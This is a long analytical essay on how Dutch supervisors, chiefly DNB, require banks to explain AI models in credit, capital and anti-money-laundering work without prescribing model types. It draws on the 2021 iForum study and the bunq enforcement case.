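# Requiring AI in finance to be explainable without prescribing the type of model

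## What does it mean for an AI system in finance to be explainable?

Explainability, in financial regulation, is the extent to which a bank or insurer can tell a person why one of its models produced a given output. A model is a statistical procedure that turns data about a customer, a payment or a loan portfolio into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will stop paying. Banks have used models for decades, but explaining them became a distinct problem when banks adopted machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software fits the model to past data, because the result can be too complicated for even its developers to follow. In *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) in Basel, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) report that supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the AI models they use for critical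 activities. Some supervisors let firms choose any kind of model and do not specify in advance how good the explanation must be.

### Supervisors and their powers

A financial supervisor is a public authority that checks whether banks, insurers and other financial firms follow the rules. In the Netherlands, the central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), supervises firms' soundness and their defences against financial crime, and the Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) supervises how they treat their customers. The European Central Bank (ECB) also supervises the largest banks. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, it directly supervises more than 100 banks, with around 85% of the banking assets in the participating countries, through joint teams of its own and national staff, while money laundering and consumer protection remain national tasks. A large Dutch bank may therefore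 have to explain one model to the ECB, another to DNB and a third to the AFM.

Supervisors exercise some of their power in advance, since a bank needs a licence, and needs approval before it may use its own model to calculate how much capital it must hold. Supervisors also examine banks afterwards. The ECB draws up a programme for each bank covering the next 12 months, which includes on-site and off-site work and the approval of internal models. If an examination reveals a breach, DNB can begin with a talk or a written warning, which DNB's *Enforcement* page classes as informal measures without a basis in law. The formal measures include an instruction, a fine and, in the most serious cases, withdrawal of the licence. An instruction orders the firm to take particular steps to end the breach. A firm that does not comply may face a caretaker, a penalty or a fine, according to DNB's *Power to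 issue an instruction* (2007).

The Dutch bank de Volksbank has been through most of this. In June 2023, after an examination, DNB (2023) instructed it to identify and assess its money-laundering risks by 1 April 2024. In January 2025 DNB (2025) fined it €15 million, at the ECB's prompting, for failing for more than five years to keep its business operations sound; the shortcomings included its internal models for calculating capital. DNB (2025) announced a second fine, of €5 million, the same day for inadequate monitoring of customers for money laundering. These were ordinary failures of risk control, not specific to AI, but banks use AI or would like to use it for both capital calculation and customer monitoring.

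### Three uses

DNB's *Perspectives on Explainable AI in The Financial Sector*, a 2021 study by the two Dutch supervisors, three major banks and other partners, looked at three uses of AI.

In consumer credit, lenders use models to help decide who gets a loan. One bank in the study had a system that marked mortgages with traffic-light colours for the staff who handle them. Another supplemented its traditional credit model with one that used customers' transaction data, and the combination led to fewer defaults.

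Transaction monitoring means checking payments for signs of money laundering or fraud. One bank ran several machine-learning models alongside its older fixed rules. One model filtered noise out of the alerts the rules produced, one scored customers for suspicion, and one looked for anomalies without using labelled examples. The output went to about 350 analysts, who investigated further with other sources.

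A capital model is a bank's own model, approved by its supervisor, for calculating how much capital the bank must hold against losses. The one in the study predicted how likely each mortgage customer was to default and how much the bank would lose if they did. The bank did not use the model in dealing with customers, so its main audiences were the bank's staff and the supervisor.

### Models that people can read, and models that they cannot

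The traffic-light system was a logistic regression with ten variables, and the capital model was a logistic regression with 10 to 15. A ten-variable logistic regression for default has this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₀x₁₀

Here p is the probability of default, the x's are facts about the applicant, and the b's are fixed weights that the software estimates from past loans. Suppose x₁ is the number of payments the applicant missed last year and b₁ is 0.7. Each missed payment then multiplies the odds of default, p / (1 − p), by e^0.7, or about 2, whatever the applicant's other nine values are. The whole model is eleven numbers, and anyone with a calculator can reproduce a result. Mistakes also tend to be easy to spot. For example, a loan officer would immediately question a positive weight on income, which would mean that richer applicants default more.

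A single decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, and a small one is as easy to follow as a flow chart. A large tree ensemble combines the results of many trees. With 500 trees, each six questions deep, there are up to 32,000 end points, and every applicant reaches 500 of them, one per tree. A missed payment may count heavily in one tree only if income is below some threshold and the account is new, and may not count at all in the next tree. Its effect differs from applicant to applicant, so no single number plays the role of b₁.

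Neural networks are worse in this respect. Even a modest one, with 100 inputs and two layers of 200 units, has about 60,000 weights. Every input feeds every unit in the first layer, a non-linear function transforms the sums, and the second layer mixes them again, so that no weight belongs to "income" or "missed payments". Nothing is secret here. The bank can print all the weights and repeat the arithmetic. What it lacks is an account short enough for a person to hold in mind. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules or nodes, and they conclude that nobody can conclusively attribute a deep network's output to combinations of its inputs. (Ten variables is already more than seven, but a reader can take the terms of a regression one at a time.)

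How easily a person can read a model depends on its size as well as its type. A logistic regression with 400 overlapping variables is very hard to read, even though it has the same formula as the traffic-light system. The useful category is therefore the inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to read directly. For any other model, a bank has to rely on post hoc explanations, in which a separate method explains the output afterwards. SHAP, a widely used method, divides a prediction among the inputs, and a counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome. These explanations are approximations and can misdescribe the model.

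A local explanation covers one output, such as why a particular applicant got a red light, while a global explanation covers the whole model's behaviour, such as what generally pushes applicants towards red. In a small logistic regression, both explanations come from the same eleven numbers. With a complex model, the two can differ because a factor that matters little on average may have decided a particular case.

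### Two words with crossed meanings

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain to a human why a model produced its output. They define interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, and so how it reached that output. By these definitions, every interpretable model is explainable, but a bank may be able to explain the outputs of a model that nobody can interpret.

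The US standards body NIST uses the words roughly the other way round. In its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, explainability answers "how" and interpretability answers "why". *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) gives the background to this usage and uses a car's "check engine" light as an example. The explanation is that the car's software detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic.

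The two schemes only roughly mirror each other. "Irregular fuel flow" would also answer the FSI's "why" question, and the FSI has no separate word for what an output means to the person who must act on it. Still, a bank that reads "interpretable" in a rule could take it as a ban on neural networks or as a request for a plain-language message, depending on whose definition it uses. The FSI's usage seems more convenient for supervision because it has a name for the difficult case, in which a bank can account for an output without being able to read the model.

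Other definitions differ mainly in who should be able to understand the system. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who found no commonly agreed definition, quote one from the OECD that refers to the people affected by an outcome, and one from a 2021 handbook of the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) that refers to what "bank personnel" can reasonably understand. US agencies rescinded the handbook in April 2026, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also warn against expecting a yes-or-no answer. A supervisor may well conclude that a model is explainable "to a certain extent", and whether that is enough depends on the context and on who is assessing the model.

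### Who needs the explanation

Broniatowski puts the designer's question as "explainable or interpretable for whom?" In a bank there are at least five answers.

- A customer whose application failed needs the reason in plain words, in order to correct an error, contest the decision or change something before applying again. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual may serve laypeople better than a technical account, for instance that the bank would have granted the mortgage had the applicant's average debt been 15% lower.
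- An analyst in transaction monitoring needs to know which features of a payment set off the alert, because that is where the investigation starts.
- A validator, a specialist who tests the model independently of its developers, needs the global picture: data, assumptions, design choices, and the conditions under which the model fails.
- The board and senior management carry the final responsibility. They need to understand the consequences and limits of the model well enough to challenge the people who run it.
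- The supervisor needs to establish whether the outputs are appropriate, whether the bank is following the rules, and whom to hold accountable if it is not.

The 2021 DNB study cross-references a longer list of audiences with ten types of explanation. Only some of these concern the model's reasoning in a particular case. Others cover the data used to train and test it, its accuracy, how the bank designed it, and the names of the people accountable for it. More explanation is not always better. The traffic-light system used a model that was about as readable as models get, but the bank decided not to show its staff in detail how the colours came about, to prevent them from gaming the system.

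### Open norms and technology-neutral rules

How a supervisor can demand all this depends on the kind of rule it has. Much Dutch financial law consists of open norms. *Begrenzing van open normen in het financiële toezichtrecht* (Joosen, 2024) defines an open norm as a rule that states a general aim, principle or criterion without specifying how a firm must meet it or how anyone should assess the result. Joosen's example is section 3:17 of the Dutch Financial Supervision Act, which requires a firm to conduct its business in a controlled and sound manner and was the basis for the €15 million fine. Such a rule can fit both a small insurer and a large bank, but it creates uncertainty and arguments about what counts as compliance.

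Supervisors reduce the uncertainty with guidance. A firm can ask for more clarity on an open norm, and DNB may then publish a statement through its *Prudent Policy* process. Most of these statements are not binding. DNB describes its Q&As as its own interpretation of the rules and its good practices as suggestions, and a firm may comply in other ways if it can show that it does. Joosen doubts that firms are always free to do so in practice, because they tend to follow a supervisor's stated views to avoid sanctions or damage to their reputation. Small firms often welcome detailed guidance because they lack the staff to work out the rules themselves, while large firms prefer more freedom in how they comply.

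A technology-neutral rule applies in the same way whatever kind of system the firm uses. Neutrality is separate from openness. "Keep the input data of every model for five years" is neutral but not open, while "control your neural networks adequately" is open but applies to only one technology. The two Dutch supervisors start from the position that standards do not depend on the technology, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *DNB and AFM release joint report on AI in Dutch financial institutions* (2024). The NVB, the Dutch banks' association, had asked for a technology-neutral framework, arguing that new uses of AI would keep appearing. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans no extra regulations for AI and relies on its existing frameworks. US practice is less uniform. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a non-enforceable document issued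 jointly with two other agencies, covers statistical models and conventional AI together but leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own.

### What a supervisor could fix

A supervisor that wants explainable AI has three things it could fix in advance.

A rule could define explainability by the type of model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring inherently explainable models for decisions in critical activities, or at least sufficiently informative explanation techniques where the model is a black box. A strict list of permitted models is easy to enforce, since an examiner only has to check which model the bank uses. But it excludes complex models even where they perform better, and it could allow a regression with 400 variables, which is hard to interpret.

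The supervisor could instead specify what an explanation must contain and let firms choose the model. US credit law takes a similar approach for customers. Under the rule that Broniatowski quotes, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal and accurately describe the factors it actually considered. The lender may use any model from which it can extract those reasons. But an explanation that suits a customer will not be enough for a validator, so a supervisor would have to write many requirements to cover every audience and use this way.

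Or it could require only that the bank explain its system, the position DNB took on anti-money-laundering systems in 2021. The bank chooses the model and the form of the explanation, and when the supervisor examines the system, it judges whether the explanation is good enough. Of the three options, this one gives the bank the most freedom but leaves it the least certain, before the examination, that its explanation will be accepted.

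## What did the Dutch central bank require, and what did it leave undefined?

In July 2019, DNB published principles for AI that came closer to defining a sufficient explanation than the 2021 study did.

### The 2019 principles

DNB's *General principles for the use of Artificial Intelligence in the financial sector* contains 17 principles under six headings: soundness, accountability, fairness, ethics, skills and transparency. DNB linked them to the legal requirement of controlled and sound business operations. It expected more of a firm when an AI application was more important to the business or its customers, or more autonomous. The document had little formal weight. Regulation Tomorrow's *DNB publishes general principles for the use of AI* (2019) describes it as a discussion paper with preliminary views, on which DNB wanted comments.

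In its last principle, on explainability, DNB wrote that the outcomes of AI models should be "sufficiently traceable and explainable". DNB explained that, where feasible, a firm should be able to show how the inputs contribute to the model's outcomes in general, how individual outcomes tend to respond when the inputs change, or both. For a model that scores payments, a bank might show that cash deposits and foreign counterparties account for most of the high scores, or that a particular alert would not have occurred if the customer had deposited half as much cash.

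This is a loose definition. DNB did not say how accurate these demonstrations had to be, and "where feasible" lets a firm argue that its model does not allow them. For models in which the link between inputs and outcomes is obscure, such as advanced convolutional neural networks, DNB proposed that subject experts periodically review the outcomes to improve the firm's understanding. DNB was already prepared to accept opaque models in 2019, provided the firm gave good reasons for choosing accuracy over explainability, documented the decision and obtained approval at the appropriate level.

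Computable, a Dutch trade publication, reported that DNB would sharpen the paper in 2020 after feedback. In 2024, DNB and AFM's *The impact of AI on the financial sector and supervision* still cited the 2019 version.

### How the 2021 study worked

The 2021 study came out of DNB's iForum, a programme for joint experiments in technology and supervision. Its partners were the AFM, the three banks, the University of Applied Sciences Utrecht and the NVB. Most of what we know about the method comes from the academic version, *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021), which a DNB employee co-wrote.

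Two researchers from the university held 13 semi-structured interviews, six with the supervisors and seven with the banks, and spoke to 21 employees in all. They started from a list of questions but followed other topics when that seemed useful. Each bank discussed two of the three uses. The interviewees checked the reports of their own interviews, and participants from all five organisations then discussed the conclusions together.

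The study used a grid from a 2020 white paper by Martin van den Berg and Ouren Kuiper. The rows are ten types of explanation, the columns are the possible audiences, and a mark in a cell means that the explanation might be relevant to that audience. The researchers asked the supervisors which types they considered relevant to their own work, and asked the banks which types they thought were relevant to the supervisors.

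DNB called the study a stock-take of current perspectives and stated at the outset that it did not propose or formulate new supervisory policies. DNB staff's statements to the interviewers are good evidence of how DNB approached AI in 2021, but they are not rules that a bank could hold DNB to or that DNB could enforce.

### The passage on money laundering

According to the study, the Dutch central bank (DNB) set no requirements for the type of AI model banks used to comply with the Dutch anti-money-laundering act, as long as they could explain the model "both to the supervisory authority and internally".

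A bank would not meet this condition if its data scientists could satisfy an examiner but its own analysts and managers did not understand the system. At both banks in the study, analysts investigating an alert received a list of the features that had contributed most to it. One of the banks produced this list with SHAP. The machine learning alerts came with more explanation than those from the older fixed rules.

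DNB had not defined what explanation would be sufficient for which type of model in which context, either in specific requirements or in general guidelines. It suggested that specific requirements are "perhaps" undesirable because banks use AI in such varied contexts. It gave no reason for the lack of general guidelines, and variety is a weaker argument against those, since a guideline can allow for it. Kuiper and colleagues put the position more firmly, writing that the supervisor assesses sufficiency "on a case-to-case basis" because the contexts vary so much. DNB's own text does not contain that phrase.

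There was also no framework defining explainability that applied directly to anti-money-laundering systems "for the time being". DNB relied instead on the general requirement of controlled business operations, under which a bank must be able to explain how its systems work. DNB reasoned that if a bank cannot explain this, part of its operations may be out of control and the bank is not managing its risks sufficiently.

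Interviewees from DNB and the AFM said elsewhere in the study that they would most likely not restrict specific AI models in advance, and that a model could be explainable either by its nature or through a post hoc method. The level of explainability they required depended on the risks to consumers, the risks to the transparency and stability of the market, and the applicable law. Whether a post hoc explanation was sufficient depended on the use and on who needed the explanation.

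The other two uses had firmer rules. Dutch lending standards limit how much a person may borrow given their finances, and the AFM expects lenders to comply in every case, so the limit explains most loan refusals. For capital models, detailed European rules had kept banks to simple regressions. In anti-money-laundering, supervisors had to rely almost entirely on the requirement that the bank explain its system.

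### What supervisors wanted to know

The supervisors marked all ten types of explanation as relevant to them for all three uses. Kuiper and colleagues report more mixed answers from the banks. The table shows how many of the responding banks considered each type relevant to the supervisor.

| Type of explanation | Consumer credit (2 banks) | Capital model (1 bank) | Anti-money-laundering (2 banks) |
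|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a particular outcome | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Data and features behind an outcome | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Data for training and testing | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Performance and accuracy | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Principles and guidelines for the design | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Process of design, development and testing | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| How the bank handles feedback | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| How the bank trains those who explain | 2 | 1 | 1 |
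| People involved in development | 1 | 0 | 0 (1 partly) |
| People accountable | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both versions of the study present the difference between supervisors and banks as a main finding, but I think the table supports a weaker claim. Of the five sets of answers, one accepted all ten types and another accepted nine and part of the tenth, so those two hardly differed from the supervisors' answers. The other three accepted six, six and four. The two sets with six match on every item and may well come from the same bank.

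Kuiper and colleagues conclude that banks tended to think explainability concerned only the model, while supervisors thought it concerned the whole system around the model. The banks' answers do not fit this conclusion very well. The only two types of explanation that every bank accepted concern how the bank designs and builds its system. Only two of the five banks accepted the reasons for a particular outcome, which is what most people would call an explanation. The banks may have assumed that supervisors inspect processes, and that analysts and customers need reasons for outcomes.

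Kuiper and colleagues offer other explanations for the difference. The bank interviewees may have known the law less well than the supervisors, and supervisors may make broad demands because laws are hard to translate into precise requirements for a new technology. DNB also observed that the participants disagreed about what "explainability" means. Some of what the supervisors wanted could count either as explainability or as ordinary supervisory information not specific to AI. To that extent, the dispute was about what to call the information, since a bank would have to hand over the same documents either way.

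The banks nevertheless warned that a demand for all ten types could look like micromanagement. Their worry is understandable, because a bank that doesn't know which explanation will be sufficient, but knows its supervisor is interested in everything, has a strong incentive to document everything. It could then face as much paperwork as under a detailed rule, even though it is free to choose its model.

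### What the banks asked for

The banks told the interviewers that the supervisors' approach was not an obstacle to developing AI, and that the rules were clear enough in many uses. They did not ask DNB for a definition. For the near future, they preferred shared "rules of the game", principles that both supervisors and banks would uphold, to strict rules. They expected lawmakers to take a growing interest in explainability, and thought clear principles would also put competing banks on an equal footing.

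They also found the supervisors' views on explainability less developed than their own and wanted more detail. They wanted supervisors to understand that explanation methods generally show only correlations and cannot make every model fully explainable. They asked how far the requirements could be relaxed if a person checks the output, and proposed a contact point or a protected test environment where they could discuss new ideas safely.

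The study does not clearly show whether the undefined standard held banks back. Participants said complex AI was adopted slowly partly because they were unsure what the rules or the supervisor would allow. Kuiper and colleagues suggest that banks may not build a system because they are unsure it will be allowed, while supervisors cannot say what is allowed until banks build something. But the hesitation was mainly in lending and capital models, where detailed rules already existed. In anti-money-laundering, where DNB had left the standard most open, explainability had not stopped banks from using more complex models, which produced fewer false alarms and missed fewer suspicious transactions. That part of the study covered only two banks, so it is weak evidence that an open standard does little harm.

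### Statements since 2021

DNB and the AFM have since said more about AI, but their main publications still do not define a sufficient explanation. In their 2024 report, they wrote that the bar for "responsible, explainable use" rises as AI becomes more important to a firm's decisions and as the possible consequences grow, but they did not specify how high it is. They said that their findings did not provide ready-made answers and that general standards would need clarification as the use of AI grew, preferably at the European level.

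The firms interviewed for that report had much the same concerns as the banks in 2021. Firms in several sectors wanted shared definitions of principles such as fairness and explainability to help them with grey areas. Some rarely or never used certain complex models because they were unsure how supervisors would treat them. Several rejected black-box models on principle.

Banks know that DNB accepts AI in transaction monitoring. An NVB paper on machine learning quotes one of DNB's published good practices, which describes an institution that uses AI for part of its monitoring and detects complex patterns better as a result. DNB could publish examples of good explanations in the same way, but banks might treat them as rules. In *Bijlage 2 Feedbackstatement*, its response to comments on this guidance, DNB noted that several respondents seemed to read the good practices as rules, and it clarified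 their status.

The NVB, the banks' trade association, has addressed some of what DNB left undefined. Its *Risk-based Industry Baseline Technical Model Documentation* (2024) describes how banks document their models so that they can explain how and why they use AI and how the applications work. The NVB lists explainability, reasonableness and reliability among the criteria for choosing a model for anti-money-laundering work. Another of its baselines, *Models in alert and event generation*, applies the same conditions to machine learning as to traditional business rules. These documents give banks a common practice to cite, but the NVB cannot decide what will satisfy DNB.

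DNB has become more specific about records and monitoring, at least for insurers. Houthoff's *Relaxation of remuneration rules, AFM Agenda 2026, DNB on insurers’ AI use* (2026) summarises a DNB survey from January 2026, which found that almost 80% of large and medium-sized insurers had at least one AI application in regular use at the start of 2025, against 21% of smaller ones. When DNB looked further, it found that insurers did not always fully document their decisions or consistently check whether applications performed as intended after launch. Before insurers use an AI application that could create or increase prudential risks, DNB now expects them to have records that let them trace the choices made in its development. It also expects them to monitor the application afterwards. These expectations correspond to a few rows of the 2021 grid, mainly those on the development process and system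 performance, and do not specify how well an insurer must be able to explain an individual outcome.

DNB's position on money laundering in 2026 is close to its position in 2021. In its yearly review of integrity supervision, *Integriteitstoezicht in Beeld 2026* (2026), DNB observes that the large banks have moved beyond the pilot stage with AI. It says that the use of AI calls for explainable models, adequate risk management, suitable governance and proportionate human control, and that how a firm implements these depends on the impact and risks of the particular application. DNB introduces no new policy in the review and promises to continue its dialogue with the sector.

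The AFM has also raised explainability without setting a standard for it. Its *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026) warns that models are becoming harder to explain as they grow more complex, and the AFM expects asset managers to tell clients how large a role AI plays in their investment policy. In *Uitvoeringswet AIV* (2026), a response to the Dutch bill implementing the EU's AI Act, the banks' association NVB repeated its offer to discuss open norms at round tables, either nationally or at the European level.

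On money laundering, an answer now seems more likely to come from the EU. From July 2027, an EU regulation and a Dutch implementing act will replace the act that DNB was enforcing in 2021. A new EU authority, AMLA, is preparing technical standards and guidelines, and DNB is contributing to work on firms' obligations in customer checks and transaction monitoring. If those standards specify what a bank must be able to explain about its monitoring system, DNB will no longer be able to leave this undefined.

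## Why does an unexplained system count as a failure of control?

DNB derived its 2021 demand for explanation from the rule on controlled business operations, which does not mention models or explanations. The demand therefore depends on the argument that a bank does not fully control a system it cannot explain.

### The duty to run a controlled business

Section 3:17 of the Financial Supervision Act requires firms to organise their operations so that their business is controlled and sound. "Controlled" refers to the firm's processes and risks. "Sound" translates the Dutch word *integer*, which is closer to "honest" and includes keeping crime and conflicts of interest out of the business.

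Three articles of the government's Decree on Prudential Rules add some detail, though they are still open norms. Article 17 requires a firm to have a clear organisational structure, division of tasks and responsibilities, and reporting lines. Article 23 requires the firm to have a policy for managing its relevant risks, with procedures that are part of its daily work. Article 10 requires it to analyse systematically where its business is exposed to crime and other misconduct.

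The anti-money-laundering act adds a narrower duty for a bank to continuously monitor its customers and their transactions, to ensure that they match what it knows about each customer and the customer's risk profile. DNB's *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), a decision on an objection by the Dutch online bank bunq, describes this as a rule that prescribes a result. The bank must also keep retrievable records of the documents and data it used.

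DNB has also applied the idea that control requires understanding in a case that was not about AI. In its 2023 instruction to de Volksbank (*Aanwijzing voor de Volksbank*), DNB reasoned that the bank could use its procedures effectively only if it identified its risks and understood their nature and the forms they take. The argument about AI applies the same reasoning to the tools a bank uses against its risks.

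### From missing explanation to missing control

Suppose a criminal group recruits 300 students who have accounts at the same Dutch bank. Each student receives about €1,200 a month from one of several shell companies and forwards most of it to a crypto exchange. The bank's monitoring model learned from cases that analysts had confirmed in earlier years, most of which involved shops and garages that deposited too much cash. In that data, a regular monthly payment from a company was nearly always a salary, and customers with salaries were rarely suspicious. The model therefore gives the students low scores, and none triggers an alert.

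This error attracts little attention. A borrower whom a bank wrongly refuses may complain, but the students have no reason to, and the victims of the original crime do not know which bank handled the money. The model also still finds plenty of suspicious garages. The bank may therefore first hear of the problem from the police. If it knew that a monthly company payment sharply lowers the score, a specialist in financial crime could ask what happens when the company is fake.

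A validator could easily miss it too. The usual test checks the model against cases it did not see in training, but these come from the same past investigations and contain hardly any students, so the model passes. A better test would invent a payroll from a shell company and run the model on it. The validator is much more likely to think of this test if someone can say what the model relies on.

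The model may also have worked well for years before the students arrived. Software can warn a bank when its data change, for instance when the average payment doubles. It is much less useful when payments look the same but mean something different, as when criminals learn to imitate salaries. The score still looks reliable to staff who have nothing else to go on, but staff who know that the model treats salaries as a sign of low risk can recognise a wave of fake payrolls as a situation it did not learn to handle.

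Eventually DNB asks why 300 accounts produced no alerts. The head of compliance can answer that the scores were below the threshold, which is true but doesn't explain what went wrong. The fault could lie in the training cases, the choice of inputs or the threshold, and different people are responsible for each. If nobody can tell which it was, nobody can properly answer for the failure or be sure it has been fixed, even if the bank has divided responsibilities clearly on paper, as the decree requires.

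DNB found misses of this general kind at bunq, whose monitoring combined fixed rules with machine learning. According to DNB, the system produced no alert for one high-risk customer whose transaction pattern was striking, especially given the customer's young age. For two other customers, DNB did not understand why the system had not flagged certain transactions when it had flagged others, some of them much smaller. DNB chose not to assess how bunq had set up the system, so the case does not show whether a better understanding of the model would have prevented the misses.

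### Control without explanation

The argument has a gap, because people control many things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. They knew from experience what it did, at what dose, and which patients it could harm. A bank could control an opaque model in a similar way. It could run the old rules alongside the model and investigate the differences, plant artificial laundering patterns to see whether the model catches them, and have analysts check a random sample of the customers it did not flag. None of these controls requires the bank to know why the model gave a particular score.

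DNB's own views leave room for this, as its 2019 proposal for expert reviews of opaque models' outcomes shows. In the bunq decision, DNB even described a way to find errors without explaining the model. An analyst who handles one alert should look at the customer as a whole, and may then notice similar transactions that the system passed over. The bank can investigate those as well and use them to improve the system. (bunq had argued that the law does not oblige a bank to keep checking why transactions did not produce alerts.)

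How far testing can replace explanation depends on how much the bank learns about its model's mistakes. A lender finds out within a few years which of its borrowers defaulted, although it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have. In transaction monitoring, the feedback is much worse. Suppose a bank has a million customers, of whom 1,000 launder money. Its model flags 5,000 customers, and investigation shows that 600 of them are launderers. The bank can then calculate that 12% of its alerts were justified, but not that the model caught 60% of the launderers, because it does not know about the other 400.

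Those 400 are spread among 995,000 customers whom the model did not flag. If analysts investigate a random 2,000 of these, they should expect to find

2,000 × 400 / 995,000 ≈ 0.8

launderers, and there is a 45% chance that they will find none. To expect to find 20, they would have to investigate almost 50,000 customers, ten times as many as the model flagged. Even then, they would have to recognise the laundering when they saw it. Artificial patterns are cheaper, but they only test for schemes that somebody has already thought of.

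The case for explanation is therefore strong in transaction monitoring, since the bank cannot easily measure what it misses and the people it is trying to catch adapt. It is weaker for a model whose errors soon become visible and whose environment changes slowly. In either case, an explanation does not amount to control. A ten-variable regression that anyone can read would also miss the students if none of its variables distinguished a fake salary from a real one, although the bank would have a better chance of noticing the omission.

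Supporters of opaque models can also compare them with the analysts they assist or replace. An experienced analyst may suspect a customer long before being able to say why, and the reasons the analyst later writes down may not be what prompted the decision. Banks relied on analysts for decades without fully knowing how they think, so it seems unfair to demand more of software.

DNB's treatment of bunq offers a partial reply, because DNB did not simply trust the analysts either. bunq's analysts chose the reason for closing an alert from a standard list, which bunq defended as a way to keep decisions uniform. DNB found that they had dismissed alerts as not unusual without any explanation, and treated this as part of the breach. It wanted bunq to investigate deeply enough to establish, from concrete and objective information, whether a customer's behaviour had a plausible explanation. An analyst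 can meet this demand without knowing how the brain works, by recording reasons that someone else can check. If DNB held models to the same standard, a bank would need checkable reasons for a model's outputs but would not need to understand every weight in a neural network.

A bank can question an analyst, give the same file to a colleague, and compare their conclusions. Analysts make different mistakes, so one may catch what another misses, but a single model makes the same mistake with all 300 students.

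bunq also defended its results with numbers. It argued that its system had generated many alerts in three of the four files on which DNB based the fine, that analysts had investigated transactions in all four, and that it had reported customers to the national Financial Intelligence Unit. DNB replied that the quality of the monitoring mattered, rather than the quantity. DNB accepted that no system is watertight, and bunq was right that a bank can usually catch more suspicious transactions only by raising more false alarms. But DNB expected the process as a whole to work for high-risk customers, and concluded that it had not.

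### Does a human reviewer make up for a weak explanation?

In 2021, the banks in DNB's study asked how far the requirements could be relaxed if a person checks the output. Human review is some reason to relax them in transaction monitoring, because the model only selects which customers an analyst looks at, and the analyst can consult other sources and reject the alert. If the model flags a bakery for a bad reason, a competent analyst will close the case, perhaps without the bakery ever knowing it was flagged.

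But analysts mainly review alerts. In the example above, they see the 5,000 customers the model flagged and may never look at the 400 launderers it missed. Human review can therefore correct many false alarms but few misses, and the misses made the unexplained model dangerous. A reviewer may catch some misses while investigating related customers, as DNB suggested, but could not in the case of the young bunq customer, whose file contained no alert to review.

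Even for alerts, an analyst who receives only a score must either accept it or investigate from scratch, and an analyst with a long queue will be tempted to accept it. The feature lists that analysts received in the 2021 study gave them something specific to check. Because these explanations made human review more useful, the fact that a human reviews the alerts seems a poor reason to omit them.

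The bunq files also show how little a review can involve. bunq said that its analysts had assessed every alert, some individually and some in batches, but that it did not record a separate assessment for each alert in a batch. DNB could not match the batch records to the alerts it already knew about, and the records contained nothing about what the analysts had investigated. DNB also found it incomprehensible that in mid-2022 many alerts, including some from the first half of 2021, still had a status that bunq said let analysts wait for the customer's answer.

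Regulators elsewhere have also become more doubtful about human review. In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, had warned that human oversight of individual outputs was an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They considered it more important for firms to retain overall accountability. Alexander wrote that they wanted firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before they introduced the technology. Generative AI can produce far more output than anyone can read carefully. The warning applies less directly to a model that sends a limited number of alerts to trained investigators, but an accountable manager would still have to ask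 about the cases that model missed.

Firms had told the Bank of England much the same. Jakubowski's *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (2026) reported in February that industry participants saw both traditional validation and existing ideas of control coming under strain. Members of the Bank's AI Consortium, where it discusses AI with outside experts, noted that keeping a human in the loop might become harder as firms adopted AI agents (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). By June, a Consortium working group had settled on a definition of explainability that focused on understanding decisions and whether systems behave as intended. The minutes list human review as one feature that can help, along with adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and documentation that others can audit. Human review seems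 more realistic as one of these measures than as a replacement for the others.

DNB has had to defend its own use of a model in similar terms. It used an isolation forest to choose which of bunq's private customers to examine. This method repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a customer as unusual if it takes only a few splits to separate that customer from the others. bunq objected that the method risked bias and was a black box. DNB answered that the model used ordinary risk factors, such as countries, transaction volumes and the number of alerts, and that its supervisors made the selection themselves, taking the model's results into account. It added that no legal rule prescribed which method to use.

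A bank could say almost the same about its monitoring system. DNB's position is stronger in one respect, because its model only suggested which files to read and DNB had to establish any breach from the files themselves. If the model did not select a bad file, DNB lost a chance to find a breach but did not fail in a duty to monitor that customer. A bank has that duty for every customer, so it cannot rely as heavily on human review of what its model selects.

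### bunq against DNB

The dispute that led to these fines began with an examination in November 2018. On 18 July 2019, DNB instructed bunq to end breaches of the anti-money-laundering act and the prudential decree. bunq objected, and DNB rejected the objection. bunq then went to the court in Rotterdam and later appealed to the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such cases. The tribunal ruled on 18 October 2022.

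DNB and bunq disagreed mainly about how a bank finds out what a new customer wants the account for. Computable reported that DNB wanted bunq to ask each new customer explicitly. Instead, bunq gave new private customers a "regular user profile", which it had developed with data analysis and AI. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* gives an example profile of a customer aged between 18 and 60, with up to 150 payments a month and a balance of at most €10,000. The bank then monitored customers and asked questions when they did not stay within the profile.

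DNB argued that bunq was doing this in the wrong order. Without specific information from the customer, DNB said, bunq was assuming the purpose of the account at the start and discovering it only later, from the transactions. DNB also argued that bunq could not recognise unusual behaviour if it gave all its private customers the same profile.

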